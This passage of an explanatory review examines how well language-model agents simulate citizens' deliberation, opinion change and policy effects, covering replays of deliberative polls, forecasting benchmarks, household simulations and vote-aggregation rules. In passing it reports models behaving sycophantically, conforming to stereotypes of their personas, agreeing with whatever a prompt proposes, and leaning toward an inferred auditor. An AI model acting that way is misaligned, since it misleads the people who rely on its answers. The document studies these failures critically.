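| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

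All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's decision. They underestimated final support for construction by 10 to 29 points. A prediction of no change from the first survey would have been off by about two points.

The intermediate stages show why a final comparison isn't enough. By the end of the reading, the share among Qwen-3.8-flash's agents had fallen from 89.0% to 61.4%, while the panel's had risen from 57.0% to 59.3%. Although they had moved in opposite directions, the two shares were only two points apart, which might have counted as a success if the test had stopped there. The agents' share then fell another 18 points during the discussion, while the real panel's barely changed. Sealed monologues ended within nine points of the debates in every model, and they didn't reproduce the panel's result either.

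The panel's opinions changed more than its figures suggest, because those figures leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Across the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Nearly a third of the participants made up their minds, and they split between the two sides in roughly the same proportion as those who already had a view. The chairman of the commission told reporters that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. The committee didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can compare the agents' switches with those of the people they represented.

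When the agents could reserve judgement, fewer of them were undecided after the debate than before it in all six models, so the direction of this change was right. The share undecided varied widely between models, from 11% to 67% before the debate and from 0% to 27% after it.

The researchers tried to fix the result by telling each agent what its respondent really thought. This moved the final figures closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, but the agents mostly took the side they had been given. Where the respondent's real answer contradicted what the agent had said after reading, 88% to 100% of agents ended on the respondent's original side. A simulation run this way largely repeats the first survey and would miss any change of mind the discussion had caused.

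### Whose arguments agents follow

The same agents took part in an experiment on sources. Jang and colleagues showed each one an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying where it came from. These are the shares that switched sides:

| Stated source of the argument | GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own previous turn | 92.6% | 81–93% |
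| No source | 74.5% | 36–91% |
| An expert on the issue | 33.5% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18.1% | 10–57% |

The first row is consistent with the effect of restating a position, since agents strongly tend to agree with whatever they appear to have said. The last row shows that every model followed an argument less often when it came from a participant than when it had no source. This is a particular problem for simulated deliberation, because most of the arguments come from other participants.

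Nobody ran this experiment on the human panel, and real people may also discount a stranger's opinion. But it would be odd for a cleaner to find the bus timetable so much less convincing because another resident had pointed it out. In all six models, an expert label made the argument less persuasive than no label did, when it might reasonably have made it more persuasive.

The researchers also checked whether the models could identify the real poll's result. All six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Knowledge of the result doesn't explain why the agents got it wrong, but it could have made them look better than they were. To test this, the researchers renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", changed the local place names, removed the date and ran the replay again. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three ended further away.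 GPT-6-luna's final figure fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, and Claude-Haiku-5.5's from 36.9% to 20.3%. The real names may have cued the result in these models, or other facts about the plant that favoured finishing it. In either case, a replay that used only the real names would have overstated how well they could handle an unfamiliar dispute.

The replay has several weaknesses. Each agent knew only five facts about its respondent and read a summary of about 340 Korean characters for each side, while the panel received a 70-page book and could question experts over three days. As in the survey tests, the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The sparse personas could explain why the starting shares for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. The limited reading and discussion explain the later shifts less convincingly, because one would expect them to change fewer minds, yet in several models the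 share for resuming moved far more than it did in the panel. Stronger models with reasoning, or agents that read the whole book, might do better, but nobody has shown this yet.

### America in One Room

The second large comparison uses America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave a model a persona for each voter, based on 13 facts such as party, age, income and state. The model answered up to 72 survey questions, then answered them again with a balanced briefing in the prompt, without seeing its earlier answers.

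They concentrated on five questions about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with statements such as that those people don't know enough or aren't thinking clearly. A negative change means less hostility:

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
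| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

People became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whether they were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Three other models' personas became less hostile, but by more than people did, and a fifth model's hardly changed. A council that relied on GPT-5.1 might cancel a public meeting for fear of angering people, and one that relied on Llama might expect a single leaflet to reconcile hauliers and residents.

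The size of the excess is less certain than its existence. Wali and Tayyab describe it as five to seven times the human change, but one of the five statements is a friendly one, that those people have "good reasons". Participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which the average counts as an increase in hostility. On the four hostile statements alone, participants changed by −0.52, GPT-5.1 by +0.65 and Gemini by −1.67, so Gemini's change is about three times the human one instead of more than six. If the friendly statement is reverse-scored, as it should be, the ratio falls to about two. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction on either calculation.

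### A briefing about pasta

To find out what caused these changes, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. They kept the questions and the rest of the prompt the same, and tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini. The two models had moved in opposite directions after the political briefing, but both became 0.75 points less hostile after the irrelevant articles.

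The two researchers conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility, because the hostility disappears without it. This is a fair inference, but the control also shows a problem with the basic measurement. An article about pasta gives no reason to think better of the other party, yet it moved both models more than three times as far as the whole weekend moved people. Some of the change after any briefing must therefore come from having extra text in the prompt.

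If that effect simply adds to the effect of the political content, the content moved GPT-5.1 by 0.50 − (−0.75) = +1.25 and Gemini by −1.36 − (−0.75) = −0.61. GPT-5.1's reaction to the arguments then looks worse than in the published figures, and Gemini's looks better. For the road charge, the council could give some agents the briefing and others an article about chess, and count only the difference between the two groups.

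The wording of the questions mattered too. The survey said "those people" and left participants to infer from context whom it meant, which a model answering one question at a time may not do. When the prompt named the other party, Gemini's personas changed by −0.34, close to the human figure, and GPT-5.1's by +0.24. When the prompt named the persona's own party instead, GPT-5.1's personas agreed 1.09 points less with the mostly hostile statements about it after the briefing, so they became friendlier to their own side.

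Wali and Tayyab explain the failures as "self-sycophancy", meaning the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. This fits GPT-5.1, whose partisan personas grew warmer towards their own party and colder towards the other. It fits Gemini less well. Wali and Tayyab say Gemini stereotypes partisans as loyal to their party, but after the briefing its personas agreed 0.42 points more with the statements about their own party, most of which are insults.

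The models were already old when the paper appeared. The runs date from December 2025 and January 2026, and three of the five models answered for only 100 personas. The exact figures probably won't hold for current models, but the irrelevant briefing is easy to repeat on any new one.

### Reading or talking?

The personas read a briefing, while the people in Dallas also talked to one another for days. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes small groups of about 13 that stayed together all weekend and questioned panels of opposing experts. Some opinions changed a great deal, with Republican support for admitting fewer refugees falling from 65% to 34%.

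Participants answered the survey before seeing any material and again just before leaving, so the results can't separate the effect of reading from that of discussion. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed little or not at all. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that participants "began to see one another as human beings" and developed empathy. If he is right, people who only read the briefing might change about as little as DeepSeek, whose change was near zero.

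Research on citizens' juries, which resemble citizens' assemblies but are smaller, suggests the opposite. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that members of an Australian jury changed their attitudes more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, surveyed three Scottish juries on wind farms at four points and also found the largest changes in the information phase. But jurors in that phase question witnesses and chat with one another, so it involves much more than reading. The juries were also small, and the Australian one had only twelve members.

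The evidence therefore doesn't settle how much a briefing alone should change a persona's views. GPT-5.1's result is still wrong, unless reading makes people more hostile and the weekend's conversations reversed that effect. A fair test would compare the personas with people who read the same text alone.

### Closer matches

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. They gave each person's starting view and the same comments to a matching agent.

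Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction. Individual errors were still considerable, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The agents changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were unrelated to those of the people they represented. Even an agent that reaches the right final view may therefore be a poor guide to which argument would persuade the person it represents.

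All six models failed when they also had to guess the starting views. This is a serious limitation for long simulations, because each round starts from the simulated results of the last one, so errors are likely to build up. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". A council would get more reliable results if it surveyed real cleaners first and simulated only their reaction to one new argument.

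The most encouraging results come from training models on human discussions. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in groups of four, with each person chatting to the other three in turn. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group, on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among people. It fell by 0.34 among agents running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on human discussions, it fell by 0.06, much closer to the human figure. Training also helped two other small models, and it helped on topics the models hadn't trained on.

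Chuang and colleagues also report that the untrained agents moved too readily towards their partners' views, which seems to contradict the Korean finding that agents discount their peers. The two results may be compatible, because an agent with an extreme opinion usually has a partner nearer the middle. If the agent drifts to the middle on its own, it will appear to follow its partner. A sealed monologue could distinguish drifting from following. The trained agents still differed from people in how individuals changed their views. These half-hour sessions between strangers also had no briefings or experts, so success here wouldn't guarantee success at simulating a deliberative poll.

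### Parliaments and citizens' assemblies

Simulated debates can also be compared with the record of what members of a parliament said. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Policy Discussions with Digital Footprints and Large Language Models*, had several models generate a British parliamentary debate on ultra-processed food and compared the results with real debates. The parties' shares of the speeches were roughly right, but many of the simulated statements took no clear position. The comparison covers only one topic and doesn't test whether anyone changed their mind. Matching the parties' shares shows only that a model can roughly reproduce how much each party speaks.

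No replay of a citizens' assembly appears to have been published. It would be harder than replaying a deliberative poll, because an assembly produces joint recommendations, and agents might reach the same ones without changing their views as the members did. To check for this, the organisers would need to survey members privately at several points, as Thompson and colleagues did with the Scottish juries. A council planning an assembly on the road charge could collect this evidence at little extra cost by surveying members before the briefing, after it and after the discussion, and by asking a separate group of residents to read the briefing without discussing it. If the council also ran the agents and sealed their forecasts before the first meeting, no model could have learned the result in advance.

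## Do simulators predict who gains and who loses?

A council can check its simulated cleaners' opinions within weeks by putting the same questions to real cleaners. Checking a prediction that the road charge will cost cleaners £25 a week is slower, because people take a year or more to change jobs, move house or buy bicycles, and by then the council may have changed the charge.

The city also has only one history. Suppose cleaners spent an average of £30 a week on getting to work before the charge and spend £55 a year later. The difference is £25, but petrol has become dearer in the meantime, and without the charge they would now be spending £38. The effect of a policy is

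effect = outcome with the policy − outcome without it

so the charge costs them £55 − £38 = £17. A simulator that predicted £25 would seem exactly right but would be £8 too high. In practice nobody knows the £38, because nobody can observe the city without the charge.

Researchers can estimate the missing figure from a similar city that has no charge. Alternatively, the council could introduce the charge a year early in randomly chosen districts. Either method needs enough cleaners in each place for a comparison, and testing a pluralistic simulator takes a separate comparison for every group. A correct forecast for one policy could be luck, so researchers have to test a simulator on many policies.

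### Forecasts scored against experts

Policy-Cast, the system in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, draws on 1,260 AI policies and 711 published analyses from law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. Its models predict whether a policy will pass, which groups it will affect, and whether each group gains or loses. They are supposed to receive only evidence from before the decision. The tests of predicted effects use policies from 2024 onward, and the training examples are all older.

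The score for finding the affected groups is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision, P, is the share of the groups named by the model that are in fact affected. Recall, R, is the share of the affected groups that the model names. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a policy affects three of 12 groups, and the model predicts that it affects four, two of them correctly. Its precision is 2/4 = 0.5, its recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and its F1 is 0.57. Predicting all 12 groups would give perfect recall, but precision would fall to 3/12 = 0.25 and F1 to 0.40.

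For gains and losses, the researchers calculate F1 separately for "benefit" and "harm" and average the two to get the macro-F1. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right on 62% of the test cases, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38 because its F1 for the other answer would be zero.

| Model | Who is affected (F1) | Gain or loss (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.10 | 0.51 |
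| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The fine-tuned model scored far higher than two much larger models that were only prompted. The larger models named too many groups. Qwen2.5-72B found 90% of the affected groups, but its F1 implies that only about a quarter of the groups it named were affected. Showing the larger models similar earlier policies changed their scores by at most 0.03.

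The small model's advantage may come partly from learning what the people and programs behind the labels tend to write, because the training and test labels come from the same mixed collection. On 260 human-researched cases about named organisations, training raised the gain-or-loss score only from 0.61 to 0.69. The larger models date from 2024, so the result doesn't show that a small trained model would beat a current large one.

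None of the labels for effects measures how well off a group was after the policy. Many record what another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found in the published analyses. The paper calls such assessments "documented judgment rather than measured welfare". If analysts wrote that a rule would hurt start-ups, a model that predicts harm is marked correct even if start-ups later thrive. Where the labels come from these analyses, a group that no analyst mentions counts as unaffected, so a model that correctly predicts an effect on night cleaners loses precision if the analysts left them out.

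Human coders find the task hard too. Two people who labelled the same 90 cases as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain agreed on 72% of them. Where both chose benefit or harm, they agreed on 39 of 41, so they differed mostly over whether there was a clear effect.

### One analyst or many agents?

Many pluralistic simulators give each group its own agent. Policy-Cast tested this design on 153 policies and 34 roles, such as chipmakers. In one version, a single prompt asked about all the roles together. In another, a separate agent answered for each role, and in a third, the separate agents read one another's answers and revised their own once. These are the macro-F1 scores for gain or loss:

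| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Separate agents, one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The joint prompt was also better at finding the affected roles. The separate agents did worse at this than a simple program that compared the bill's wording with the role names.

The paper's explanation is that a model can compare the groups when it sees them all at once. That is plausible, but the joint prompt also asked for the view of a neutral policy analyst, while each separate agent had to play one group, such as the chipmaker, and reason only from that group's interests. The loss in accuracy could therefore come from the role-play. Asking a neutral analyst about one group at a time would separate the two explanations. In the meantime, a council could use a single analyst prompt to estimate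 the effects on all groups and keep the personas for judging those effects.

Longer descriptions of the groups did not reliably improve predictions. Telling DeepSeek-V3's separate agents what people in their role do, want and fear lowered their score from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding sixteen examples of earlier policies with known labels raised the score in eight of nine combinations of model and method. For the road charge, evidence of what happened to shift workers in other cities would probably help more than a longer description of a cleaner.

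### Laws and alliances

The researchers tested forecasts of whether a policy passes on 99 bills, 38 of which had become law. The score averages the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a model gets right, so guessing gives 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, because Congress passes very few AI bills. A language model given the bill scored 0.80. Adding earlier events raised this to 0.89, but the choice of events may reflect hindsight. In a check of 50 policies, 229 of the accepted events came from analyses published after the bill's date, and an analyst who knows that a bill became law will pick out the events that led to its adoption. A group of agents scored 0.96, but used models trained after the dates of 64% of the bills.

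The agents also proposed alliances. For the US research pilot in the earlier NVIDIA example, the agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. Both companies did contribute to the pilot, but separately, as two of six firms. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of the 77 proposed alliances joined American and Chinese parties. When agents were asked to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 proposed alliances joined the two.

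Unlike history, a simulation can be rerun from the same moment with one event removed. The researchers reran 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another's proposal. Agents took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases without the proposal, in 35.5% with the full proposal, and in 40.5% when the prompt merely listed the action as an option. The other agent's arguments therefore had no measurable effect beyond making the option known. If simulated hauliers adopt a van-sharing scheme after hearing from the shopkeepers, the council can't assume that the shopkeepers' arguments persuaded them.

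### Simulated institutions and farmland

Policy-Cast produces a verdict directly from a policy's text. An agent-based model calculates the intermediate steps, and some researchers use language models to make the decisions of the people or institutions in it. *InsNet-CRAFTY v1.0* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated institutions to CRAFTY, a model of European land use in which 17 types of land user compete for land to produce meat, crops, timber and other things. If the supply of one of these falls short of demand, producing it becomes more valuable and more land is used for it.

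Language-model agents act in this system once every ten simulated years. One agent analyses the land model's figures, another cites European law, one lobbyist argues for farmers and another for conservation. An agent playing the European Commission reads all this, sets targets for meat production and protected land, and divides a budget between an agricultural and an environmental institution. It must write its decision in a fixed format so the land model can read the numbers. Every two years, the two institutions adjust subsidies and protection by if-then rules, and the land users respond. In *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, simulated institutions steered meat production through taxes. HoPeS, the prototype by Zeng and colleagues in which a user can play one of the roles, also connects to CRAFTY.

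Between 2016 and 2076, the top institution raised both targets in small steps. Protected land reached about 30% of the total, while meat production stayed below its target. The agricultural institution ran short of money early and the environmental one built up a surplus, but the top institution avoided large changes to the budget. In 2046 it inexplicably handed out only 70% of the money. In 2066 the research agent ran out of time, so the lobbyists argued without any data.

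The land model uses data for an established scenario of climate and economic change, but the researchers had no such data for the institutions. They read the agents' text to judge whether it was coherent and suited each role, counted words, and examined the simulated budgets and land use. None of these methods compares the agents' decisions with those of a real institution. Real governments often change budgets slowly, which makes the result believable, but a language model may also divide money cautiously because it tends to give moderate answers. The reported figures cover meat, protected land and budgets, so they don't show how much income any group of farmers would lose.

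### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), officials checked simulations against their own experience. The three researchers worked for 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team. Their first prototype had 100 simulated students who received a lockdown announcement and passed on rumours about it. The officials thought rumours were important but distrusted the simulation because they had nothing to compare its output with. In past emergencies, people had talked in private channels that the team couldn't see.

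The project then simulated the annual graduation ceremony, which officials could watch. As in the land-use work, the model combined two methods. GPT-4.1 generated each agent's intended destination and its messages to others, and ordinary rules moved the agents through the stadium. The officials' corrections to early versions were useful in themselves. One official asked whether people with disabilities would need the exit with a ramp, a requirement that had not come up before.

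At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers found that more than half the people present were family and friends. The simulation had included only students, but the worst crowding came when students went to look for their guests. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with about 13,000 agents, including families. The officials then judged that the new version matched an ordinary departure, which takes about 20 minutes.

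This was a weak test because the researchers had just revised the model to fit that ceremony. Testing it on the next year's ceremony would have been fairer. An ordinary departure also tests how well the model represents aisles and bottlenecks, but not how well it represents people's response to a bomb threat. The officials still trusted the model enough to simulate emergencies with it. In these simulations, moving the volunteers who guide the crowd made little difference, but opening an extra exit in the north-west corner reduced by 23% the time it took for 80% of people to leave. That result depends heavily on the stadium's layout, so it deserves more trust than one that depends on how people interpret an announcement.

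Officials used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers before the 2025 ceremony. They later adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and sent the proposed exit for a feasibility review. None of these changes has been tested in an emergency. The 80% measure also leaves out the last fifth to leave, who may include many of the people with limited mobility. If the extra exit had no ramp, it could speed up the evacuation without helping them.

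### Twelve million households

In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest simulation of effects on households. They built 500 million artificial household profiles from survey data and simulated 12 million of them. A small language model, YN-mini, made each household's choice, and a separate program calculated the resulting cash, debts and payments month by month. The run took just under four hours on 14 specialised processors.

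Each household could put off a purchase of 20,000 yuan or borrow half or all of the money for it. It then faced the same choice with a purchase of 30,000 yuan and a higher credit limit. In the second case, average spending over a year was 2,887 yuan higher, and the share of households that defaulted on a loan was 1.7 percentage points higher. The effect was largest among households headed by people aged 25 to 34. All 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase both times.

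That unanimity is a reason for doubt, and the researchers recommend testing it against real behaviour. Simulating more households can't correct the model's biases, just as running 20,000 scenarios couldn't correct the causal diagram in the Japanese study of 2050. In a smaller test based on 207 real records, raising the purchase and the credit limit by half increased simulated spending by 17,148 yuan when the case was written in English, but by only 1,194 yuan when it was written in Chinese.

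On choices that people had already made, YN-mini gave the recorded answer to 74.6% of survey questions. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 71.8% of the time. On a matched sample, GPT-6-Astra, a much larger general model, scored 69.3%.

The researchers ran a separate test of a policy change, China's income tax cut of October 2018. They simulated the spending of 1,060 households from September to December and compared the forecast for the whole year with what the households had spent. They also ran the simulation for each household without the tax cut to measure the cut's effect on simulated spending. The cut gave households an average of 221 yuan by the end of the year.

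| Forecast | Average error for the year, in yuan | Simulated effect of the tax cut on spending, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Same spending as before | 52,421 | – |
| Perfectly rational households | 53,128 | +250 |
| YN-Lite-4B | 53,990 | +503 |
| YN-master-9B | 51,312 | −904 |
| YN-mini | 72,430 | −2,006 |

YN-master-9B forecast annual spending most accurately, even though its households received 221 yuan from the tax cut and reduced their spending by 904. Annual spending is a weak test of how households respond to the tax cut, because the first eight months were identical in all the simulated forecasts and an error of a thousand yuan in the response is tiny beside an average error of more than 50,000. Accuracy also differed between groups. YN-master-9B was more accurate than the rational households only for the richest third, and slightly less accurate for the others.

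The survey can't establish the true effect. Spending grew less in households with larger expected gains from the tax cut, but these households may differ in other ways, and the study presents the link as purely descriptive. A fall in spending four times as large as the extra income is hard to believe, but disproving it would require a comparison with similar households that didn't get the money.

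### Rebates and lost jobs

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a wider range of changes. Its 32 tasks were based on six American household surveys, and 14 of them involved a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, including the 2001 tax rebates, the 2008 stimulus payments and the loss of a job. The models received a household's background and recent history and had to predict, for example, what it spent after the payment arrived.

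On the numerical tasks of this kind, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 13.6% less error than a forecast that households wouldn't respond at all. Decision trees trained on each task did better, at about 21%, but they need data from people who have already experienced the policy, which a council doesn't have for a charge it hasn't introduced.

Training a small model on other tasks didn't solve that problem. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary household forecasts and averaged 16 of its predictions. It then beat Fable 5.1 on new numerical cases of the same kind. Training also reduced its error on the policy tasks, but the error was still 13% larger than the no-response forecast's. The success of Policy-Cast's small model may therefore not extend to policies unlike those in its training data.

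Scores were about as good on data released after most of the models' training had ended, so the models probably weren't just reproducing memorized answers. They could still predict spending well without capturing the rebate's effect, by predicting that households would return to their usual habits. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to simulate each household with and without the rebate, and compare the difference with estimates from real households that received the money at different times.

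The models made two kinds of error. The median household said it would spend or give away 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, but three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. When the same models had to predict which of several things would happen to a person, they chose the most common outcome too often. In one task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. They also missed every worker who stopped looking for a job. A simulator that made both errors could overstate how much the average cleaner would cut her other spending because of the road charge, and miss the few cleaners who would give up their jobs.

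## Whose values does the simulator carry?

Even if a simulator predicted every effect of the road charge correctly, its results would still depend on choices that no forecast can settle. Its designers decide which policies to compare, which groups to list, what to measure, how the discussion runs and how to combine the verdicts. Opinions built into the language model also affect the results. Any of these can favour one policy even if every figure in the report is correct.

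### Options, groups and values

A council that wants the £10 charge can choose to compare it only with doing nothing, leaving out options such as a £5 charge or a bus lane. Outsiders can catch this without seeing the software by checking the options tested against what opposition councillors, unions and other cities have proposed. They can then ask the council to run the missing ones. They should also check what "doing nothing" means in the model, because any charge looks good if the designer assumes traffic will otherwise double.

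The list of groups is harder to judge, because no list is the correct one. Occupation and working hours are useful for describing effects, since everyone who drives into the centre at four in the morning pays the same £10, but they may be much less useful for describing judgements. Clusters that Sorensen built from value profiles predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A simulator may therefore need one set of groups to show who pays and another to show who objects. An outsider can test a group by splitting it, for example into cleaners with and without children at home, and running both halves. If the verdicts differ, the original group may have combined people who disagree. The difference could also come from the model's stereotype of parents, so the outsider should check it with a few real cleaners.

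Designers also choose what counts as a good result. In the Takaharu study, questions about the environment had almost no weight because the goal was residents' own well-being. That equation would not represent a resident who cares about the river for its own sake. Ma and colleagues warn that fixed answer options can also leave out what people value. An outsider can look for such omissions by asking some residents an open question about what matters to them in the decision, then counting the answers that have no column in the report.

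### Three groups and two policies

Suppose farmers make up 20% of a village, retirees 30% and newcomers 50%. Policy X builds houses on farmland, and policy Y repairs the village's empty houses. Each group scores both policies from −10 to +10:

| Group | Share of residents | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 20% | −6 | +2 |
| Retirees | 30% | +2 | +2 |
| Newcomers | 50% | +6 | +2 |

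If every resident counts equally, X scores 0.2 × (−6) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 2.4 and beats Y, which scores 2.0. If every group counts equally, X scores (−6 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 0.67 and loses to Y, which still scores 2.0. Y also wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group, because X leaves the farmers at −6 and Y leaves nobody below +2.

Now the designer merges farmers and retirees into one group of "established residents". Their score for X is the average over the people in the group, (0.2 × (−6) + 0.3 × 2) / 0.5 = −1.2. The results change as follows:

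| Rule | Three groups: X against Y | Two groups: X against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average over residents | 2.4 against 2.0 | 2.4 against 2.0 |
| Average over groups | 0.67 against 2.0 | 2.4 against 2.0 |
| Score of the worst-off group | −6 against 2 | −1.2 against 2 |

Averaging over groups now favours X, although no resident has changed their mind. The table no longer shows the farmers' loss of 6, only that established residents mildly dislike the plan.

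Splitting a group can have the same effect. If the designer keeps the farmers and retirees separate but splits the newcomers into families, commuters and people who work from home, all scoring X at +6, the average over groups becomes (−6 + 2 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 2.8, and X wins again. Regrouping can't change the average over residents, but that average lets a large group outvote a small one that has much more to lose. The worst-off rule still picks Y after the merger, but only because Y does so little harm. If Y scored −2 with everyone, that rule would choose Y with three groups (−2 against −6) and X with two (−2 against −1.2).

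Each rule is defensible, so the fault is in not disclosing which one was used. An outsider who knows every group's size and score can recalculate the result under all three rules in a few minutes. To detect the merger, they also need the spread of scores within each group, which would show that 40% of the established residents scored X at −6.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that can seem to imply that every method of combining judgements is arbitrary. It concerns rules that turn any possible combination of voters' rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three further conditions at once. If everyone prefers A to B, the result must rank A above B. The order of A and B in the result must depend only on how the voters rank those two, and not on what they think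 of C. And no single voter may always get their way. The voting cycle in the paper by Asa and colleagues is a small instance of the theorem.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the village because there are only two policies, and a simple majority vote between two options meets all of his conditions. The groups also gave scores, whereas the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. The three rules disagree about the village because they are based on different ideas of fairness.

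The theorem does apply to a simulator that ranks three or more policies from the groups' rankings alone. Its designer has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't determine which. One way is to accept, as KITA AI does, that there will sometimes be no complete ranking. Another is to let a third policy influence the order of two others, which gives whoever draws up the list of policies power over the result (adding a policy likewise moved the others in Kato and colleagues' triangle). Anyone with the rankings can test for this influence by removing a losing policy and applying the rule again.

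### Is a farmer's six the same as a newcomer's?

Scores contain more information than rankings, but averaging them assumes that a point means the same in every group. Perhaps the newcomers use the scale more freely and give +6 where a farmer would give +3. Halving their scores gives +3 for X and +1 for Y. They still prefer X by the same ratio, but the average across residents is now 0.9 for X and 1.5 for Y, so Y wins.

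This problem is related to Arrow's but separate. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless one person's points can be compared with another's. Protecting the worst-off group also requires a comparison, to decide who is worst off. Converting everything into pounds does not remove the need to compare people, because £10 a shift is a larger sacrifice for a cleaner than for the owner of a haulage firm.

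When one language model writes all the scores in a persona-based simulator, they look comparable, but they include the model's guess about how strongly farmers feel compared with newcomers, which is one of the things the village is arguing about. An outsider can't find the true conversion rate between the two groups' scores, but can test how much the result depends on it by shrinking one group's scores until the winner changes. Here, cutting the newcomers' scores by a little more than a fifth would reverse the ranking by average over residents, and a report that declares X the winner at 2.4 to 2.0 should say so.

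### The model's own opinions

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with the public's. Leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal respondents than to those of the general population, as Törnberg and Schimmel recount in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). Törnberg and Schimmel tested six later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found the same lean. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

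In Europe, how closely models match people's views varies with class and religion as well as politics. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models' answers to 47 questions from the European Social Survey with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and less religious, and more with Swedes than with Bulgarians. The gaps are modest. On a question with ten possible answers, the gap is about 0.4 of a step between people with the most and the least comfortable household incomes, and about 0.9 between Sweden and Bulgaria. Perhaps unexpectedly, people living on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than city dwellers were. High agreement can also result from picking the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The two models that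 agreed most with the public, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to do this.

Models differ in how they treat local issues by default. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a 2026 study of that year's Swedish election, had six models write about 107 political proposals. GPT's texts were mostly balanced or ambivalent on 77 proposals, while Grok's were mostly supportive on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38. The proposals came from left and right, so this support may reflect a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt puts forward. The same model could support "introducing a road charge" or "keeping the roads free", depending on which one a council asked about.

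Language models express opinions even when they haven't been assigned a persona, such as a cleaner or a shopkeeper. Taubenfeld and colleagues showed that simulated participants drift towards these opinions in discussion. An outsider can look for this effect by running the simulator's questions without the personas, then reversing the wording. If the groups' verdicts are close to the model's answer without personas, and change when it changes, the report probably reflects the model's opinions rather than the groups'.

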